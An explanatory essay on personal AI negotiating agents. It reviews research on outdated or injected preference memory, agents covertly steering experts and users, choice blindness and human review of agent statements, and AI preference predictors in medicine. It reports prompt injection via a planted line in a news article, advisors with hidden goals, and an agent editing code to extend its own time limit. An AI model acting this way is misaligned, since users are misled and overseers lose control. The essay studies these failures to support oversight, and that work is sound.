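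A model's own preferences can also influence its advice. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute found that five models gave donation advice that matched the models' own preferences, though the simulated users they advised didn't always share them. Deleting Ana's old email wouldn't help with either problem.

### Old wishes and passing remarks

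An agent can also keep using a preference after the person has changed their mind. *TRACE* (2026) presents a system for keeping agents' memories valid and includes a case where it failed. A user first preferred familiar places and predictable outings, then described wandering through unfamiliar neighbourhoods with no plan. When a cousin proposed a six-hour guided tour with a minute-by-minute schedule, the system retrieved both facts but based its advice on the old one because it hadn't recognized that the newer one replaced it. Similarly, Ana's three-year-old email is in the model's input alongside yesterday's messages, and it still applies unless she or the software cancels it.

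She might never say that she has changed her mind, and the only sign might be that she asks a piano tuner for a quote. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said* (2026), an AI-written summary, describes a study in which nine models handled changes almost perfectly when users stated them outright. When an event only implied the change, the models were right 2.2% to 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for people. Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of a test raised accuracy by 52 points, but it also led models to override preferences that users had stated explicitly. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but if they hold up, a fix for stale profiles could make the agent worse at following instructions.

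The opposite mistake is to treat a passing remark as a lasting preference. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user. In one version, the user mentioned in an unrelated chat, such as one about organizing a garage, that they get anxious and are hopeless with numbers and forms. The models recorded this in their notes in 78% to 100% of episodes, and one comment about paperwork became a general trait. The remark had a small effect on later answers, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro showed an effect clearly larger than that of having had the chat at all.

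A preference the user had actually stated caused more harm. Saving the line "prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of answers that left out something critical from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. On choices that depend on a person's own priorities, such as what kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini picked an option without explaining the trade-off 38% of the time, but almost never did so with neutral memory. If Ana once asked for shorter updates, her agent might recommend a March sale and leave out the rent she would give up.

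Preferences about interruptions carry the same risk because, as *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) points out, they depend on context and change over time. Ana may have told her agent not to ring her at work about a television refund, but she would still want a call about the piano.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether eight recent models could tell when a stored preference applies. Each of its 1,227 pairs put the same preference and request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. The models did fairly well when they could choose from four replies. Claude Opus 5, for example, got both situations right 66% of the time. When the models had to write their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs and got both right in only 4% to 18%. With a stricter prompt, GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both answers in 54% of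 pairs, down from 71%.

Some of the test's right answers are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured coffee and has just enough credit left for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 lost marks for advising them to skip the urn and go to another shop, though a real coffee snob might do that. Lu and colleagues also left out answers that offered one option for each situation. Even so, models are much better at choosing a suitable reply than at writing one, which resembles the earlier finding that they can identify what a character knows but fail to use it.

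### Facts that the person never supplied

When the profile lacks a detail, a model may make up a plausible one, as the agent in Project Deal did when it invented a house move, or it may fall back on a stereotype, as digital twins often do. If the software saves the made-up detail, it looks just like something Ana said.

Other people can supply false details too. Cahyono had models summarize a news article containing one extra line addressed to AI assistants. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro recorded in every episode that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. After that, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out something critical. The same line worked about as well on these two in a forwarded email or a shared document. Claude Haiku 5.5 never saved it, and GPT-6 Luna never saved the part about warnings. Ben's agent could do the same by adding a sentence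 to the furniture list saying that Ana likes quick settlements and doesn't want to discuss household items.

Telling the model not to leave out anything important mainly made it say that it had left something out. A better method was to have the model first list what the user needed to know, using only the question and the relevant facts, and then bring in the profile. The method also reduced how often models chose for the user, from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek and from 40% to 0% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Ana's agent could likewise work out what her instruction requires before it opens her emails.

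### Choices that seem to confirm the model

An agent that believes Ana wants a quick sale will mostly show her quick sales. Suppose nine out of ten packages it shows her have a sale date in March or April. If she doesn't care about the date and picks at random, about 90% of her choices will be quick sales, and the agent may count that as evidence that it was right.

The agent can avoid this mistake by comparing what she chose with what it showed her:

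Share chosen / share shown = 0.9 / 0.9 = 1

A ratio of 1 is no evidence of a preference. If she had chosen quick sales 90% of the time from an even mix, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Recommendation systems have long had this problem. *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues) notes that a record of someone's choices depends on what the platform displayed and leaves out the reasons for them.

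Ana's wishes might also really change. After weeks of reading about the advantages of selling in March, she may come to want a March sale, and then the agent's predictions will be accurate partly because the agent influenced her. An accuracy test can't reveal this, because it compares the predictions with what she wants now.

People give language models many opportunities for such influence. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 68,000 prompts from public datasets and another 140,000 donated by 52 people. It found that people increasingly ask language models to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job, and often don't realize how much they do it. Participants who saw an analysis of their own use said they were dissatisfied with it. This is evidence that people rely on the models, but it doesn't show how much the answers change what people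 want. Together with the donation study, it still gives reason for concern, because the models' advice tended to follow the models' own preferences.

Some of an agent's influence is welcome. If Ana softens her position because she learns that her niece has started lessons, she has changed her mind for a good reason. She can track how her preferences change by ranking a few packages before the agent starts work and ranking them again later. If she can explain what changed her mind, and would have found it persuasive coming from a friend, the agent has probably helped her. If she can say only that March now seems the obvious choice, she should ask to see some September packages.

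### What developers ask of their models

An agent that ignored the profile would also serve Ana badly, because it would stick to a badly chosen price limit without comment and have to call her about every armchair. Inferences from a person's own words can be quite good. In Cruz and colleagues' tests, a language model that had read people's past reviews predicted their choices about as well as a conventional recommender trained on around a million interactions.

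The large developers accept this argument. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

The new Spec also limits how a model may use its predictions about a person. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its warning that a model which follows instructions only literally fails where people need it most, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out what a person might think on reflection, for example that they could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of their decision as a decision they have made. This comes close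 to banning substitution, and it would stop Ana's agent from justifying a deal by saying she would have wanted it after a week's thought.

The revision has a new subsection about context. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as explaining how memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. By Mowshowitz's account, models should adjust to a user's history without overgeneralizing from it or overriding the details of a request, and should use it silently or naturally where possible. Using it silently makes conversation smoother, but also makes it harder to notice when a model is following its picture of the user instead of the user. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases.

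Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its models, asks Claude to look beyond a person's immediate request to their final goals and unstated standards. It also asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Someone who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it finds but needn't fix them. Similarly, an agent helping Ana would remind her what she once wrote about the piano and ask whether she would consider a trade.

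*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes how Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. Anthropic concedes that an agent loses most of its usefulness if it stops at every possible question.

OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree. OpenAI's text is clearer about predicted decisions, and Anthropic's example of the bugs is easier to turn into an instruction. But both documents describe how the companies intend their models to behave. The overrides that AlShikh counted were unannounced changes to other people's work. Anthropic uses the example of the bugs to tell Claude to avoid such changes, yet Claude models made them most often. Ana therefore has to check what her own agent does.

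### The profile-swap test

A person can check whether an agent is following its profile of her instead of what she asks by giving it the same instruction with different profiles and counting how often its action changes when it shouldn't. Priyanshu and colleagues used the same method with 32 profiles, but two are enough for a home test.

1. Write 20 instructions that settle a point, such as "Keep the piano, whatever Ben offers", and 20 that leave one open, such as "Divide up the small furniture sensibly."
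2. Prepare two profiles of about the same length that differ in one respect. One contains the email about the monster. In the other, Ana writes that she misses playing. For instructions about other subjects, change a fact that bears on them.
3. Run every instruction with both profiles in an invented negotiation, with identical messages from the other side. Record the offers the agent makes and the terms it accepts.
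4. Run every instruction a second time with the first profile, to see how often the action changes by chance.
5. Run every instruction once with no profile.

Subtract the changes in step 4 from the changes caused by swapping. Three agents might produce these invented results:

| Agent | Settled points: profile swapped | Settled points: same profile again | Open points: profile swapped | Open points: same profile again |
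|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the profile | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Uses it where it should | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Substitutes | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The last agent changed its action on settled points 40% of the time after a swap and 5% of the time by chance, so the profile accounts for about 35 percentage points. Without the open instructions, the first agent, which doesn't use what it knows about Ana, would look as good as the second.

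Running the agent without a profile can reveal a failure that swapping profiles can't. If the agent gives up the piano with either profile and with none, swapping changes nothing, even though the agent has disobeyed her every time. The cause is then probably the model's own judgment or its prior, and editing the profile won't remove it. She should therefore also count how many settled instructions the agent broke in each run.

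The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for these counts. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports cases in which a model adopted a preference from its input without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

A clean result on 20 instructions is only mildly reassuring. An agent that follows its picture of the person instead of the instruction 14% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing all 20, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. With 60 instructions, an agent that does this about 5% of the time has roughly the same chance of passing them all.

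Ana can also write some instructions twice, once loosely ("get me a quick sale") and once precisely ("get me a sale by 31 March"). If the profile only changes how the agent acts on the loose versions, she can solve much of the problem by being more exact. If it also changes how the agent acts on "Keep the piano, whatever Ben offers", she can take the old email out and run the test again.

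## Having the person check what was said in their name

Suppose Ana's agent passes the profile-swap test and spends an evening negotiating with Ben's. The next morning she has a draft deal and forty messages written in her name. Most designs rely on her to read them and raise any objections. When OpenAI added an agent mode to ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before doing anything important. Passi and Singh (2026) quote this promise in *The Oversight Fallacy* and doubt it. They argue that people can step in usefully only if they know what the system can do, can see what it did, and still have the time and the means to change it.

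In practice, few people object. Only 8 of Habermolt's 91 users revised an opinion, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't realize they were losing out. Perhaps they never looked closely, but even careful reading may not be enough.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far experts make their own decisions when they work with an agent. They recruited 50 people experienced in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative paid for an advisory service, and each participant had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it.

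Along the way, they faced four choices of method, each between two defensible options, such as whether to weight all farms equally or give large farms more weight. For each of these choices and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, not alter the data, and change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

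Participants followed the agent on 86% of the method choices, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) adds that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't reliably reduce the effect.

The coin flip for the final recommendation moved it by only 17 percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But the method choices had already shaped the estimate behind the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the leans assigned for those choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Ana's agent could likewise shift the price of the flat by choosing which valuation to start from, without arguing about the price.

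Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that nobody suspected the coin, though six guessed that the study was about AI's influence.

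The agent could influence decisions without deceiving anyone. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option and stated its own view first on 77% of decisions. On 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many of them probably had no opinion for the agent to change, and Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along.

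Going along with the agent was reasonable. According to 凤凰网, 55% of analyses done without it had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65.

The trial has some weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, and they used a single task with synthetic data. They also told the agent to take sides, though agents seem to do this anyway. When it wasn't told which way to lean, the trial's agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that models covertly steer advice toward their own opinions.

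### From the farm to the flat

The analysts knew statistics but not farming and had no stake in the result, whereas Ana knows whether she wants the piano. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suspects that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them, and that their susceptibility also depends on how well the agent's leaning matches their own. The trial didn't test this, but it seems likely. Ana should be hard to sway about the piano, but she may have no more of a view on whether "by March" refers to signing the contract or receiving the money than the analysts had on the size of farms.

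Both options were defensible, so the 86% isn't an error rate, and a reviewer who looked only for mistakes would have found nothing to correct. Ana can therefore check every sentence, find them all true, and approve a deal that would have been different if her agent had favored the other option.

People are at most somewhat harder to mislead about personal decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people considered everyday scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Some of the AI advisors had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option. These advisors moved preferences towards it by as much as 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and 20 points in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of the people they had steered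 called them helpful, depending on the advisor and the type of scenario.

In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build agents that would speak for them about household energy. They each corrected a written profile of themselves, then answered three test questions and compared their agent's answers with their own. If the answers differed too much, Fell's software updated the profile and ran the test again. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well.

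Fell then put new questions to the people and the agents separately, and their answers matched only partly. One question was about slowing electric car charging when little renewable power is available. Some people objected that they might need the car urgently. The agents had no information about cars and talked about the benefits for the grid. Whenever a person and an agent took opposite sides on this question, the agent was in favour. The agents also never answered "neither", though some people did.

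Fell stresses that these results show only a pattern, since there were 12 participants. People's views on unfamiliar questions also aren't stable. But the participants had good reason to be satisfied, because they had mostly seen their agent after it had been corrected to match them. Some had also moved towards the agent's views. One supported making an energy discount depend on when people use power, but after reading the agent's point that poor households would struggle to change their habits, said the agent had captured "everything that I would want".

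### Defending answers they never gave

A person who reviews an agent's statements has to notice when one of them isn't her view. Psychologists have tested a similar ability by secretly changing people's own answers, and they call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey on moral questions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many then argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

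The effect also appeared during a close Swedish election. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, changed voters' answers to ones from the opposite political camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that immediately afterwards, people in such experiments sometimes like the swapped option more.

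Later results are less uniform. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, repeated the procedure in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, unlike in Sweden. People there were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the alterations in one experiment and 41% in another. The designs differed in several ways, but one suggested reason is that the first used a paper trick and the second a computer. People know that computers malfunction, but they rarely suspect that answers on paper have changed. The highest rate comes from *Self-delivered misinformation*, where people corrected 61% of 161 altered answers, though 72% of them missed at least one of the three altered answers they were shown.

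Ana has an advantage over these participants because she knows that an agent wrote the messages and can expect mistakes. But they could have remembered the real answer they gave a few minutes earlier, and on many points in the negotiation Ana will have no earlier answer to remember. The Argentine result suggests that an easy precaution is for Ana to mark any statement she feels lukewarm about, even if she can't find anything wrong with it.

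### Before, during or after the talks

Passi and Singh divide oversight into steering an agent before it starts, monitoring it while it works, and auditing it afterwards. For the flat, the comparison might look like this, with rough guesses for the time:

| When Ana checks | Cost | What she can catch | What she will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the talks | Half an hour, once | Old facts, wrong limits, missing deadlines | Anything Ben's side raises for the first time |
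| During the talks | A few minutes each time, often at a bad moment | A wrong concession before Ben relies on it | Small shifts between one question and the next |
| After the talks | An hour or more of reading | Invented details and the overall pattern of concessions | Packages that the agent never proposed |

Checking beforehand makes the best use of Ana's time, because correcting one line of the profile corrects every message that would have relied on it. Checking afterwards is much more useful if the deal doesn't bind her until she approves it, which is called ratification. If the agent has already committed her, checking can only improve the next negotiation.

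The person needs to check more than the final terms. Passi and Singh mention an agent built by the company Sakana AI to automate research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Someone who saw only the results wouldn't have known this. Passi and Singh also point out that a very reliable agent can be harder to supervise than a bad one, because people stop expecting mistakes.

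Splitting the work into parts may help the person check it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more got further but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the task. Ana can likewise approve the price, the date and the piano separately, then check that she still likes the whole package.

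### A review procedure

1. Before opening the record, Ana writes down what she would accept on each point. She does this on paper, where the agent can't read it. *Advising or Convincing?* warns that a model which adopts the user's position leaves them more confident without having tested it.
2. She reads the concessions first, each next to what she got in return. They can cost her the most, and she will be less attentive by the fortieth message.
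3. She traces every claim about herself to a source in the profile and checks its date. The agent should quote the source, so that she can see whether it repeated her words or drew a conclusion from them. A claim with no source counts as invented until she confirms it.
4. She asks for the best argument against the deal. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose having agents make the strongest case for each option, since theirs gained its influence by arguing for only one.
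5. Where the agent's statement differs from what she wants now, she records either "the agent got me wrong" or "I changed my mind".

Part of her record might look like this:

| What the agent told Ben's side | Source | Ana's note beforehand | Her verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana doesn't want the piano | Email, three years old | Keep it | The agent got me wrong |
| Ana has no room for a piano | None | There is room | The agent got me wrong |
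| Ana wants the dining table | Message last month | Wants it | I changed my mind |
| Ana would wait until June for a higher price | Inferred from the cost of a month's delay | March only | Both |

She gave up the table after reading in the messages that Ben's family eats at it every Sunday. The agent was right about her before she changed her mind, so its accuracy score should stay the same, but her profile needs a new, dated entry. The June sale is trickier because the agent was wrong about her when it sent the message, but its argument then convinced her. If she records only that she now agrees, the agent will seem to have known her better than it did. Without the note on paper, she might not remember that she ever disagreed.

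The verdicts also call for different responses. When the agent got her wrong, she should correct the source and look for other messages that relied on it. When she changed her mind, the earlier messages were accurate at the time, but Ben's side may need to know about the change.

### How many statements to check

After several negotiations, Ana may want to know how often her agent misstates her views without rereading everything. She can draw statements at random and check those. Suppose she checks 30 and finds nothing wrong. As with the profile-swap test, that could be luck. In a sample of n statements, the highest true rate of misstatements p that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

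p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a person checks 30 statements an agent made in her name and finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the agent's error rate is 9.5%, so it could still misstate her about one time in ten. Dividing 3 by the number of statements approximates this bound.

| Statements checked | Highest plausible rate if none is wrong | Highest plausible rate if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
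| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A hundred statements with no errors are much more reassuring, but an error rate of 3% isn't negligible. If a negotiation contains 20 statements about Ana, an agent with that error rate has a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong, assuming its mistakes are independent.

The calculation also assumes that Ana recognizes every misstatement she reads, which the choice-blindness experiments make doubtful. If she notices only a share s of them, the limit rises to p / s. If she noticed 61%, the best detection rate in those experiments, finding no misstatements in 30 statements would still allow a true rate of up to 16%, and finding none in 100 would allow up to 5%. At 22%, the limits would be 43% and 13%. Those experiments used sleight of hand, so their detection rates may not apply to her.

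The person can estimate s, the share of errors she catches when she reviews a record. A friend takes an old record and changes ten of the statements about her, some obviously and some slightly, and she reviews it as she usually would. If she finds six, s is about 0.6, though ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate.

A random sample of the agent's messages measures its general accuracy, but it can easily miss the one message that gives away the piano. Ana should therefore read all the concessions and sample the rest. The sample should come from several negotiations, because one mistaken belief can produce a dozen wrong statements in the same conversation.

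### When the agent should stop and ask

Under the delegation rule, an agent should ask when a wrong guess would be worse than the interruption, so it has to notice when it is guessing. The most direct evidence suggests that models struggle to do this. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether eight models adjusted how they handled a conversation based on how reliable a user's preference currently was. Their scores for choosing a fitting strategy fell by more than 35 percentage points once preferences became uncertain or the user revised them.

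The models were far better at identifying the right strategy than at using it, though targeted training improved the results. For models without that training, it could help to split the task. Before each offer, the software could have the model choose whether to state Ana's view, hedge, or check with her, and then have it write the message. This would use the skill the models are better at, but the study doesn't show how well it would work in a negotiation.

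Fixed triggers depend less on the model's judgment. Ana's agent should stop and ask if:

- an offer relies on a claim about her that has no source;
- two sources disagree, or the only source is older than a date she has set;
- Ben's side raises something that her profile doesn't cover;
- the offer gives up anything on her list of things that matter.

The second trigger would have caught the old email if the date she set was later than the email. The agent's explanations can also be a sign that it is guessing. When Fell's agents lacked specific information, they tended to cite a person's "core values", whereas the people themselves mentioned a sick child or the television. If Ana's agent justifies a concession by saying she values family, it is probably guessing.

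The agent would also do better to ask for Ana's view before giving its recommendation. "I suggest accepting Ben's offer of a March sale, with the piano going to his daughter. Do you agree?" puts the agent's view first, as in most of the analysts' decisions. The agent could instead write "Ben offers a March sale if his daughter gets the piano. What would you like to say?"

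## Deciding which disagreements an agent may settle

An agent that always correctly predicted what Ana would accept would still have to justify deciding for her. The argument for letting it decide is that acting on a correct prediction of what someone would accept respects that person, so if the agent correctly predicts that Ana would accept a deal, it may accept the deal without asking her.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction*, an article about medical decisions for children, finds the same two premises in the usual standard for treating adults who can't decide for themselves: the patient would have chosen a certain option, and others should therefore choose it for them. The second premise is an ethical claim. Better profiles and models can make the first premise true more often, but they don't help justify the second. We can test the second by assuming that every prediction is correct and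 asking what could still be wrong.

### "She would have agreed"

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's criticism of John Rawls. Rawls defended his principles of justice by asking what people would agree to in an "original position", a hypothetical perspective for reasoning about justice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Dworkin replied that hypothetical agreements don't bind anyone, as Engelmann (2010) recounts in *The Original Position Revisited*.

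Dworkin imagines owning a painting without knowing that it is valuable. On Monday he would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out what it's worth. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have said yes on Monday.

Even if the agent predicts what Ana wants on Wednesday using everything she knows by then, the prediction doesn't give it permission to settle the disagreement for her. Suppose Ana would give up the piano today in return for a March sale, and Ben knows her well enough to predict it. He still can't collect the piano while she is at work and explain afterwards that she would have agreed. Her agent can't act on a correct prediction alone either.

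The prediction is still useful. Dworkin allowed that a hypothetical agreement can draw attention to some other argument that an arrangement is fair. If Ana would accept a deal, it probably serves her well, and that is a good reason for the agent to recommend it.

### What an early settlement leaves out

People also change their minds, like the patients in the review cited by *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, but this mainly supports a delay before any deal binds Ana. She could equally regret a deal she signed herself. However, if she knows she is about to commit herself, she can wait a week, and she loses that option if an agent settles for her on Tuesday night.

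Discussion can change minds too. Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher after whom the Habermas Machine is named, held that a rule is legitimate only if everyone it affects could accept it in a free exchange of reasons. He insisted that real people have to hold the discussion, since nobody can work out the result alone. The political scientist James Fishkin based an experiment, the deliberative poll, on a similar idea. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated groups, questions experts, and then answers the questionnaire again, often with different opinions. An agent that predicts Ana's answers to the first questionnaire doesn't account for what she would have learned before the second.

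How much she loses depends on the discussion. In the study of pluralistic agents, taking part directly changed people's preferred budgets only slightly more than being represented did. The siblings' two phone calls made things worse, and a third might too. But a conversation can also bring out facts that are in neither profile. Ana might tell Ben that she misses playing, which she has never written down.

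Ben has his own claim to hear from Ana, which she can't waive for him even if she gives up her right to be asked. Suppose her agent correctly predicts that she regrets what she said in the second call, and it sends Ben an apology in her words. Ana hasn't apologized, even though she would have written the same thing. If Ben finds out, he will probably feel worse than if he had heard nothing.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI proxies for medical decisions, cites research suggesting that people in tense situations may prefer delegating to an AI because it works as an "emotional buffer". That is a fair reason to let agents arrange the removal van, but it is less convincing for the apology, which Ben would value partly because it is uncomfortable to make.

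### Permission beforehand and approval afterwards

Ana can avoid Dworkin's objection by giving actual consent, for example by telling her agent, "Divide the kitchen things however you like." The agent then predicts her wishes in order to carry out her instruction, as a friend would if she sent him to buy a birthday present.

Delegation works only as far as Ana understood what she was handing over. The agents in Project Deal traded based on one short interview. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment* asks whether the owners had authorized each particular deal, and whether the agent that bought a duplicate snowboard had exceeded its mandate. Ana also gives real consent when she says "Handle the flat for me," but she may not have imagined that it covered the piano.

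Ratification, her approval after the event, deals with that problem, provided the agreement stays a draft until she gives it. But by the time Ana reads the draft, Ben has read it too and may have told his daughter about the piano. Ana can still refuse, but if he has told her, refusing means taking something away from a child, and a simple yes or no from Ana wouldn't show that pressure.

The remaining reply is that many people would otherwise have no say. One of the nine owners in the siblings' building works nights and has never attended a meeting. Having an agent argue for her view of the repair fund, even imperfectly, is probably better than leaving her unrepresented. This reply is persuasive for people like her, but it does little to justify using an agent for Ana, who could answer a text message in her lunch break.

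### Medicine, where nobody can ask

Doctors and philosophers have tested these arguments on much harder cases. When a patient can't decide, the substituted-judgment standard directs a surrogate, usually a relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) opens with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose doctors have to decide whether to keep feeding her through a tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

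Relatives correctly predict which treatment a patient would want only about two thirds of the time. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical model that would estimate a patient's choice from surveys of similar people. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a demographic group. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, responded with a personalized version, the P4, a language model that would be fine-tuned on the patient's own emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers, with extra training on the most relevant material. It would predict which treatment the patient wants, how they would want others to make the decision, and how sure they are about both.

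Several objections to the P4 would stand even if it were accurate:

- **Reasons.** Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argue, in Earp and colleagues' account, that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a patient's wishes. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands this of relatives. If a son correctly reports what his father said about life support, doctors don't ask whether he grasps why.
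- **Process.** Jakob Mainz points out that people may care how others work out their wishes. A patient might refuse to have a prediction based on her social media posts, even a correct one. Earp and colleagues would let people choose the sources in advance or decline the P4 altogether.
- **Pressure to obey.** *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the P4 worked well, relatives and doctors might feel obliged to follow it, even when they believed something else would be better for the patient.

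Mainz's objection is the strongest against the idea that a correct prediction is enough, and the available figures suggest it would be worth asking people how they want decisions made for them. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8% of patients still prioritized involving their family once they learned how often relatives misjudge what patients want. Most people might therefore accept a predictor, but a hospital that imposed one on everybody would ignore the wishes of about a fifth of its patients.

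Other critics doubt the accuracy of digital twins. In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) argue that digital twins don't respect a patient's autonomy. They worry, among other things, that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the view most common in its original training data while appearing to speak for the patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues call this a technical problem that testing can settle. That's reasonable, but the digital twins that kept reverting to the model's prior show that the risk is real.

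*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that if a patient's files contain clear evidence of what the patient wanted, someone can find it and read it, and if they don't, a model trained on those files has little evidence to predict from. The argument is a bit too simple, because many weak hints can add up to a decent prediction that no relative would have time to put together. Still, it fits the siblings' case well, because Ana's agent is guessing unless she has written down what she wants for the piano.

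### Early trials of preference predictors

As of April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested a full P4. The closest thing is a predictor that Starke and Jox themselves later helped build with conventional machine learning. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The researchers built one model from demographics, one from data typical of health records, and one from richer personal information. All three predicted people's answers more accurately than their own partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%. How impressive this is depends on how often the most common answer alone would have been right.

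Language models do about as well. Tina Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices between treatments with roughly 70% accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers from a patient to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

Sim and colleagues got a higher figure by having people train the agent themselves. In four workshops, 15 people aged 40 and over set out their preferences, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. Participants and agents agreed 86.7% of the time, which would be 65 of 75 decisions. The sample is tiny, and everyone was deciding about an imagined future. But six of the 15 couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them, so the reply about people who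 have no voice is serious here. Some participants wanted the agent to act as their proxy only if a human signed off.

Testing on real patients is harder. A researcher at Harborview, a Seattle hospital, plans to compare predictions with patient data, according to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*. He can confirm that a prediction was right only if the patient survives and recovers enough to say so. Those patients may well view the treatment that saved them more favorably than patients who did not recover would have.

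Even a modestly accurate predictor could be worth using when the patient can't speak and the decision can't wait. That argument would apply to Ana's agent only if she were in the same position, for example under anaesthetic with a buyer's offer due to expire before she woke.

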